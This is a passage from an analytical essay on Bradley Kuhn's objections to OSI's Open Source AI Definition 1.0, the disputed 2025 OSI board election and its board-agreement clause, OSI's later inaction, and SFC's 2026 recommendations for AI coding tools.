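Kuhn says OSI refused to require training data because it saw no use in a definition that every AI system then available would fail. He puts this rationale in quotation marks but names no source. The exact words appear only in his post and copies of it, so they are best treated as his report of OSI's position.

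Still, the board's recorded demand for "positive examples" is similar. A participant in the *Draft v.0.0.9* thread quoted a blunter version, under which the set of compliant systems could not be "empty". In OSI's press release, Mozilla's Ayah Bdeir warned against a "gold standard" that no model builder would meet. Outside OSI, Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, found the lack of a data requirement disappointing but pragmatic, because such a requirement might have disqualified all the popular models.

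But this rationale doesn't explain the decision very well. Some existing systems could have met a rule requiring public data, and the same forum participant gave OLMo and StarCoder2 as examples. Dropping the requirement also didn't bring in the popular models, since Llama 2 and Mixtral failed the definition anyway. A rule requiring *freely licensed* data might well have excluded almost every system, but Kuhn conflates the two rules in his post.

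Kuhn also complains that OSI engineered the definition "as a retrofit" to suit an existing system. There is stronger evidence for this than he gives, because OSI tested its rule by checking whether Pythia still qualified. But Pythia comes from a nonprofit research group. Kuhn also claims that the compromise amplified the role of stakeholders "who would financially benefit" when OSI declared their systems open source. He doesn't name them, and of the five systems that passed, only Google's T5 came from a technology giant. Companies could still benefit later by publishing their code and weights while keeping their data private.

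### Speed and corporate influence

Kuhn argues that because there were so few AI systems to examine in 2024, OSI was bound to treat whatever the first companies did as legitimate. He says its haste also made it vulnerable to "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the body that sets its rules. As evidence, he points out that Microsoft's GitHub was the "Thought Leader" for OSI's early work on AI.

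He contrasts this with the OSD, which he dates to February 1999, at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted programs such as the GNU C Compiler. His date is a year late, since OSI was founded in 1998 and a participant in the *We heard you* thread dated version 1.0 of the OSD to February of that year. The gap was about eleven years, which hardly affects his argument.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) overstates the length of the same history. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, it says that more than two decades passed between the GNU Manifesto, an early statement of free software principles, and the OSD, and adds that for AI "we cannot wait decades". The manifesto appeared in 1985, so the gap was about thirteen years, close to the "at least a decade" that Kuhn thinks AI will need.

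OSI had a serious reason to hurry. At the board's public question session on 29 October, attended by about 30 people, Sayeed Choudhury said that regulators were already using the term "open-source AI" without defining it. Tracy Hinds said people had demanded a definition, telling the board "we need this yesterday". Brockmeier reports that Gaël Blondelle added that vendors were misusing "open source" and that OSI would have lost ground on the OSD itself. Cailean Osborne, an Oxford researcher in the Pythia working group, said in OSI's final report that the EU's AI Act contains exceptions for open source AI but does not define it.

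Kuhn replies that OSI can't stop Meta from calling Llama open source in any case, because it never secured a trademark on the term. Chestek more or less accepted this at the session, saying that "communal shaming" was probably the most powerful remedy. Kuhn's reply answers Blondelle well but Choudhury poorly, because a legislator looking for a definition to cite doesn't need OSI to own a trademark, and would get less help from a document labelled "recommendations". The need for a definition was real, but it also made mistakes in the definition more harmful.

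The record on corporate influence is mixed. Six of the 32 listed working group members worked for Meta, Microsoft, Google, Intel or Samsung. One of the six, Justin Colannino of Microsoft, also sat on the board that approved the final text. OSI says that such participants joined "in a personal capacity", though with "various degrees of direct involvement" from their employers. It was unwise to let Meta's employees vote on what a model's makers must release, and to let them cast negative votes when most members could not.

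If large companies did capture the process, however, they gained little from it. The definition excludes Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 and requires the full training code, which most leading developers keep secret. According to Zacchiroli's message to the Debian list, Meta was lobbying EU regulators to adopt its own idea of open source AI instead of OSI's. Some companies also complained to OSI that the drafting moved too fast for them to agree on an official position. The definition does let companies withhold training data, but OSI had other reasons for allowing that.

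### The missing artists

Kuhn argues that people who understand software should not decide alone what openness means for systems that companies train on other people's creative work. He asks, "Where were the painters, the novelists, the actors," and also lists playwrights, musicians and poets. The Open Source Definition (OSD) was easier to write because the programmers who wrote it were defining terms for their own field.

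OSI did plan for such people. Its list of stakeholders included "subjects", people whom AI affects without their choosing to use it, and gave content creators as an example. OSI counted more than 50 volunteers from nearly 30 countries, over 40% of them Black, Indigenous or other people of colour, and over 30% women, transgender or nonbinary people. But it also reported that nearly all the volunteers were subjects, since AI had used their data in some way or affected them, and a category that broad can't show whether novelists had a say.

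The published lists support Kuhn. The working groups' members came from universities, companies, nonprofits and public bodies such as the Ghana Health Service, and OSI identified none of them as a professional artist or writer. The closest to an artists' representative in Paris was someone from Creative Commons, which writes licences that many artists use. Two organisations endorsed the definition as "subjects", the Digital Public Goods Alliance and OpenForum Europe, and neither is an artists' group. The lists are incomplete, since OSI didn't publish the names of those at the first workshops, and they give people's employers, so they wouldn't show whether someone made art or wrote outside their job.

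It is less clear that artists would have helped Kuhn's case on data. Those who object to companies copying their work might like his ideal of training only on freely licensed material, but they would have good reason to oppose a rule that made developers republish material that isn't freely licensed.

Meanwhile, the board was hearing the opposite complaint. Anne-Marie Scott said at the public session that the process had brought in people who "may not have always affiliated themselves with open source", and Thierry Carrez thought this had frustrated OSI's traditional supporters, who were no longer the only people being heard. OSI had included many more people, mostly AI researchers and policy specialists.

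### Whether OSI could tighten the definition later

Kuhn's last objection is that mistakes in version 1.0 will be hard to fix. Once companies rely on that version, he argues, OSI will find it "nearly impossible" to declare that systems it counted as open source no longer qualify. Because OSI was planning only incremental updates, "we are likely stuck" with the main problems forever. Recommendations would have avoided this, because nobody loses a label when recommendations change. Johnston had made a similar argument before the release and proposed a long trial period for the release candidate.

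OSI answers that version 1.0 is only a beginning. Choudhury called it "a stable definition, but it's not permanent", and Chestek said that the way OSI had implemented its principles was "the piece of it that we know is going to change". In September the board had already made a committee responsible for maintaining the text. Maffulli (2024) told members in *Members Newsletter* that the committee would develop ways of updating the definition in consultation with stakeholders. One forum participant pointed out that the OSD had gone from version 1.0 to 1.9 before it settled.

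None of this fully answers Kuhn's point that the rule is easier to loosen than to tighten. If OSI tightens it, some developers lose a label that they may have advertised or used to claim a legal exemption, whereas loosening it disqualifies no existing system. OSI could reduce the disruption by letting old systems keep a label with the version number, but then two standards of "open source AI" would be in use at once.

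Even so, "nearly impossible" was too strong in October 2024. Every system known to qualify had released its data at some point, so few developers would have lost their status under a rule requiring publication. That number would grow only as companies that withhold their data began to qualify.

Other critics doubted that waiting would help. Amanda Brock, the chair of OpenUK, told The New Stack that defining open source AI was a mistake because the market would "consistently shift and change". Perens wanted OSI to apply the existing OSD to AI, and told Cassel that it should have published a procedure for doing so. Both were still unconvinced a year later, according to FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025). Of the three, only Kuhn asked OSI to keep the definition's text and change its status.

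## The attempt to repeal the definition, and where Kuhn and OSI stand now

Kuhn wanted OSI to repeal the OSAID, republish the text as recommendations, and say that it had issued a definition too soon. He didn't propose a replacement, so "open source AI" would have had no official meaning until the field settled. Only OSI's board could do this, and he stood for election to it in early 2025.

OSI polled two electorates for board seats: its affiliates, about 76 other organisations, and individuals who pay for membership. Four affiliates nominated Kuhn. He shared a platform with Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat and former OSI director, who stood for an individual seat. Kuhn's candidate page, the Open Source Initiative's *Bradley Kuhn*, lists four planks:

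1. Repeal the OSAID.
2. Adopt a process for reviewing licences that OSI approved in the past.
3. Remove a "code of silence" from the agreement that directors sign.
4. Welcome directors who use free software for their OSI work.

Kuhn called all but the second urgent, because recent changes had taken OSI "out of alignment with community consensus" among free software charities. That claim is doubtful for the definition. Kuhn said Debian supported his platform, but the Mozilla Foundation, itself a charity, had endorsed the OSAID. He gave a better reason in a campaign post, which was that OSI hoped to persuade the EU and other governments to adopt the definition officially. This made the stakes "reasonably high", as Kuhn (2025) put it in *Repeated Mistakes Lead to Unfair OSI Elections*.

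### The case for mending it

Carlo Piana, who chaired OSI's board when it adopted the definition, was seeking re-election to an affiliate seat. He wanted to defend the OSAID and fix it if necessary. His approach would leave lawmakers a definition to cite while OSI worked on a better one, but it would also keep the disputed data rule in force.

Piana also objected to how the reformers wanted to work. He argued in *A Vision for OSI's Future* that directors owe a duty to the organisation, that "public contradictions weaken the organization's credibility", and that anyone who could not accept this should step aside. A candidate for the individual seat endorsed his platform.

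Harish Pillay, who has also stood for an individual seat, offered a compromise in a talk in Bangkok three days before voting closed. In *Open Data For Accountability*, Pillay (2025) suggested renaming version 1.0 the "Lesser OSAID", after the Lesser GPL, a more permissive relative of the GPL. Version 2 would require developers to publish their training data in full. Users would at least know from the name which kind of system they were getting. But OSI would have to immediately settle the question that Kuhn thinks needs another decade.

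A third opponent of the definition, Luke Faraone of Debian, never reached the ballot. OSI had advertised one affiliate seat and two individual seats, and corrected this to two affiliate seats and one individual seat only after nominations closed. According to Kuhn, Debian did not nominate Faraone as an affiliate candidate because it did not want to compete with Kuhn. Faraone instead filed for an individual seat but missed the deadline, for which most of OSI's announcements gave no time or time zone. Kuhn asked OSI to reopen nominations, though he admitted that the mistake about the seats helped him by giving him two to aim for in a small field. He considered the errors innocent and wrote that he did not think the election was "rigged".

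### The duty to support board decisions

The third plank mattered to repeal because OSI's board agreement lets directors disagree during deliberations but then requires them to "support publicly all Board decisions, especially those that do not have unanimous consent". A director elected to repeal the OSAID could have proposed repeal, but would have had to support the definition in public until the motion passed. The joint platform called this "a self-imposed gag order" and asked for "more conventional language", as quoted in Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election*.

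Piana's argument has some force, since legislators would be less likely to rely on a definition that OSI's own directors were attacking. But the clause also hides how much support the definition has on the board, so the public would have no way of knowing if half the directors came to favour repeal.

Voting closed at 10:00 Pacific time on Monday, 17 March 2025. About an hour later, OSI emailed candidates asking them to sign a board agreement by Wednesday morning, 47 hours after the email. Kuhn (2025) reproduced the email, with the subject line "TIME SENSITIVE: sign OSI board agreement", in *Signing Board Agreement Merely To Be Considered for a Directorship*. According to Kuhn (2025), in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results*, Fontana had asked about signing at the candidates' orientation, and the board's chair, Tracy Hinds, had told everyone that they need not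 sign unless they won. Kuhn and Fontana each returned a signed agreement before the deadline, but struck out the clause on public support.

OSI did not accept the altered copies. It removed both men from the count, along with Bentley Hensel, who had signed the agreement but returned it late. Piana kept his seat, Ruth Suehle won the other affiliate seat, and McCoy Smith won the individual one.

The two sides describe these events differently. Hinds told Open Source Watch that Kuhn and Fontana had refused to sign and "therefore decided to make themselves ineligible". She said the agreement had existed in its current form for five years and no earlier candidates had announced that they would not sign it. Maffulli said OSI had asked for signatures because it heard during the voting that some candidates did not intend to sign. Kuhn insisted that his signed copy was sufficient and accused OSI of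 going on to "tamper with the ballots". Maffulli replied that Kuhn's copy was not the agreement the board had sent and everyone else had signed.

OSI was entitled to insist that all its directors accept the same terms. But the polls were only advisory, so the board could have counted every ballot, published the totals and still declined to appoint anyone who would not sign. OSI has since accepted part of the criticism. In an April update to its results page, *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025), it said that it should check candidates' eligibility before voting begins and ask them to sign an agreement when they are nominated.

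### Votes that nobody has counted

The published results give no votes for the three excluded candidates, so they cannot show how many voters wanted repeal. Voters cast only 48 ballots for the affiliate seats and 159 for the individual seat. OSI recorded one affiliate ballot and 11 individual ballots as "empty".

Some of the empty ballots may have come from people who voted only for excluded candidates, though OSI does not explain them. But their number wouldn't measure the reformers' support. Voters ranked the candidates, and in such a count, a ballot for an excluded candidate passes to the voter's next choice. Someone who ranked Fontana first and Smith second would appear in the results as a supporter of Smith. For the same reason, Piana's victory doesn't show that affiliates preferred his approach to Kuhn's.

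Kuhn recommends "OSI election ends with unsatisfying results", Joe Brockmeier's report for the news site LWN, over his own account of the election, which he calls "(understandably) biased". In a comment on that report, *Everything hinges on the real vote tally*, josh (2025) argued that if the excluded candidates had received only a tiny share of the votes, people would conclude that OSI's members did not want the reforms. This gave OSI a reason to publish those candidates' vote counts if they were low, but its refusal is not good evidence that they were high, since it might have refused either way.

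A representative of an affiliate in Hong Kong asked on OSI's forum for the original results. A petition then called for a full count and, according to FOSS Force (2025), said that OSI had deliberately never counted the missing votes. In July 2025, Kuhn was still urging people to sign it. OSI's results page still has only the reduced tally, and there is no sign that OSI has released the rest.

A full count would have been useful but hard to interpret. Some people presumably voted for Kuhn because of his long record in free software or because they disliked the board agreement, and some who wanted repeal may have voted for other candidates. To measure support for repeal, OSI would have to ask its members and affiliates directly.

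### What OSI has done since

Two years after the release, OSI has not repealed or revised the definition or issued a binding interpretation of the data rule.

OSI has been promising a new version for more than a year. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), the programme entry for OSI's October 2025 talk on the definition's first year, said the talk would cover recommendations to the board for "clear and actionable steps" towards an update. When OSI advertised for a new executive director, it listed the next version among the job's key initiatives. In autumn 2026 it began holding small discussion meetings called salons, with the first planned for Raleigh on 21 October and another for Barcelona on 27 October. OSI wants participants to "identify areas of consensus and disagreement". They meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal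 who said it. This may encourage candour, but will also make it hard for outsiders to tell whose arguments shape the next version.

Maffulli, the definition's main advocate, stepped down in October 2025. The board had thanked him in September for, among other things, "the creation of the OSAID", according to the minutes in the Open Source Initiative's *Face to Face Board Meeting* (2025). At the same meeting, the board postponed a proposal for advisory councils, including one on AI and data, until it had a new director. Deborah Bryant filled in until April 2026, when OSI appointed Duane O'Brien, who had led open source work at the bank Capital One. FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026) reported that he would face a community still concerned about both the definition and the election.

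In January 2026 OSI cancelled the spring board election in which that community would have voted, and set up a working group to review how it chooses directors. OSI's *2026 OSI Elections Update* (2026) called past elections "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". Readers of LWN's *OSI pauses 2026 board election cycle* (2026) disagreed about the motive. One thought it looked like an excuse to cancel the election, while another pointed out that boards of part-time volunteers decide slowly.

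Kuhn had suggested something similar in March 2025, when he wrote that he would support letting OSI's board choose its own successors, as most nonprofits do, if OSI preferred that, since the elections gave voters only an illusion of power. The change may be more honest, but it removes the means by which he tried to repeal the definition. The working group was due to report by September 2026 and published an update, the Open Source Initiative's *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised* (2026), on 2 December.

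### Who relies on the definition

OSI has used the definition to lobby governments, but there is little evidence that any government has adopted it. The September 2025 minutes describe a letter from members of the European Parliament to the European Commission. Jordan Maris, OSI's EU policy analyst, presented the letter as part of his work to promote the OSAID. It criticised companies that call their AI open source while restricting how people may use it. That complaint doesn't depend on the rule about training data, so a stricter definition or the original OSD would have supported it equally well.

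The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, exempts general-purpose models from some duties if their developers release them under a free and open source licence and publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. Developers don't have to publish the training data or training code, so a model can qualify without meeting the OSAID. In June 2026 OSI announced that it had helped the G7 countries produce a vision for AI openness, which suggests that governments listen to OSI but not that they have adopted its definition.

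The definition's influence on developers is also hard to find. In its 2025 review, the Open Source Initiative noted that IBM and DeepSeek were releasing more of the training code for Granite and R1, and praised OLMo for using open datasets. But OLMo's makers had published their data before the definition existed, and OSI did not show that the definition had influenced IBM or DeepSeek. OSI conceded that many people still use "open source AI" to mean only that the weights are available.

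If few developers or laws depend on version 1.0, Kuhn's warning that OSI would be stuck with its mistakes has not yet come true.

### SFC's recommendations on coding tools

On 18 June 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) published *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, guidance for people who use AI to write free software. SFC's copyleft and right-to-repair team wrote it with volunteers, after listening sessions and four years of policy work that began with an essay by Kuhn. Because it is a collective work, it shows SFC's position, and Kuhn's only indirectly.

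The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) states that the recommendations are not definitions. It calls a fully free system, like the one described in its 2024 aspirational statement, an "Impossible Dream" for now, and accepts some use of proprietary tools as a strategic compromise. In a passage that Jacob Kaplan-Moss quotes on his blog, SFC says that its long-term goal is still to eliminate proprietary technology, but that activists should meanwhile "mitigate the harms that we cannot immediately eliminate". It also considers whether the tools might help free software. SFC's announcement said that the guidance was for contributors who reject these systems as well as for those who use them, by choice or because an employer requires it. One of the first replies to the announcement complained about "a both sides approach".

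The document's form closely fits Kuhn's 2024 position, since SFC published recommendations, as he had asked OSI to do, and invited feedback for later updates.

SFC's compromise on proprietary tools is harder to reconcile with Kuhn's personal practice. During the 2025 election he refused on moral grounds to sign the board agreement through DocuSign, a proprietary service, and emailed it instead. But he was asking for directors to be free to avoid such software, not for the others to give it up. The compromise also doesn't contradict his objection to the OSAID, which was about what OSI calls open source. SFC can tell a programmer how to limit the harm of a proprietary assistant without calling the assistant free.

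The "Impossible Dream" is more awkward for Kuhn's side, because in it SFC says that its own ideal coding assistant is out of reach. OSI had defended its data rule partly by arguing that a definition should describe systems people can actually build. But this argument does little to help OSI against a rule that would only require developers to publish their data, since some already do.
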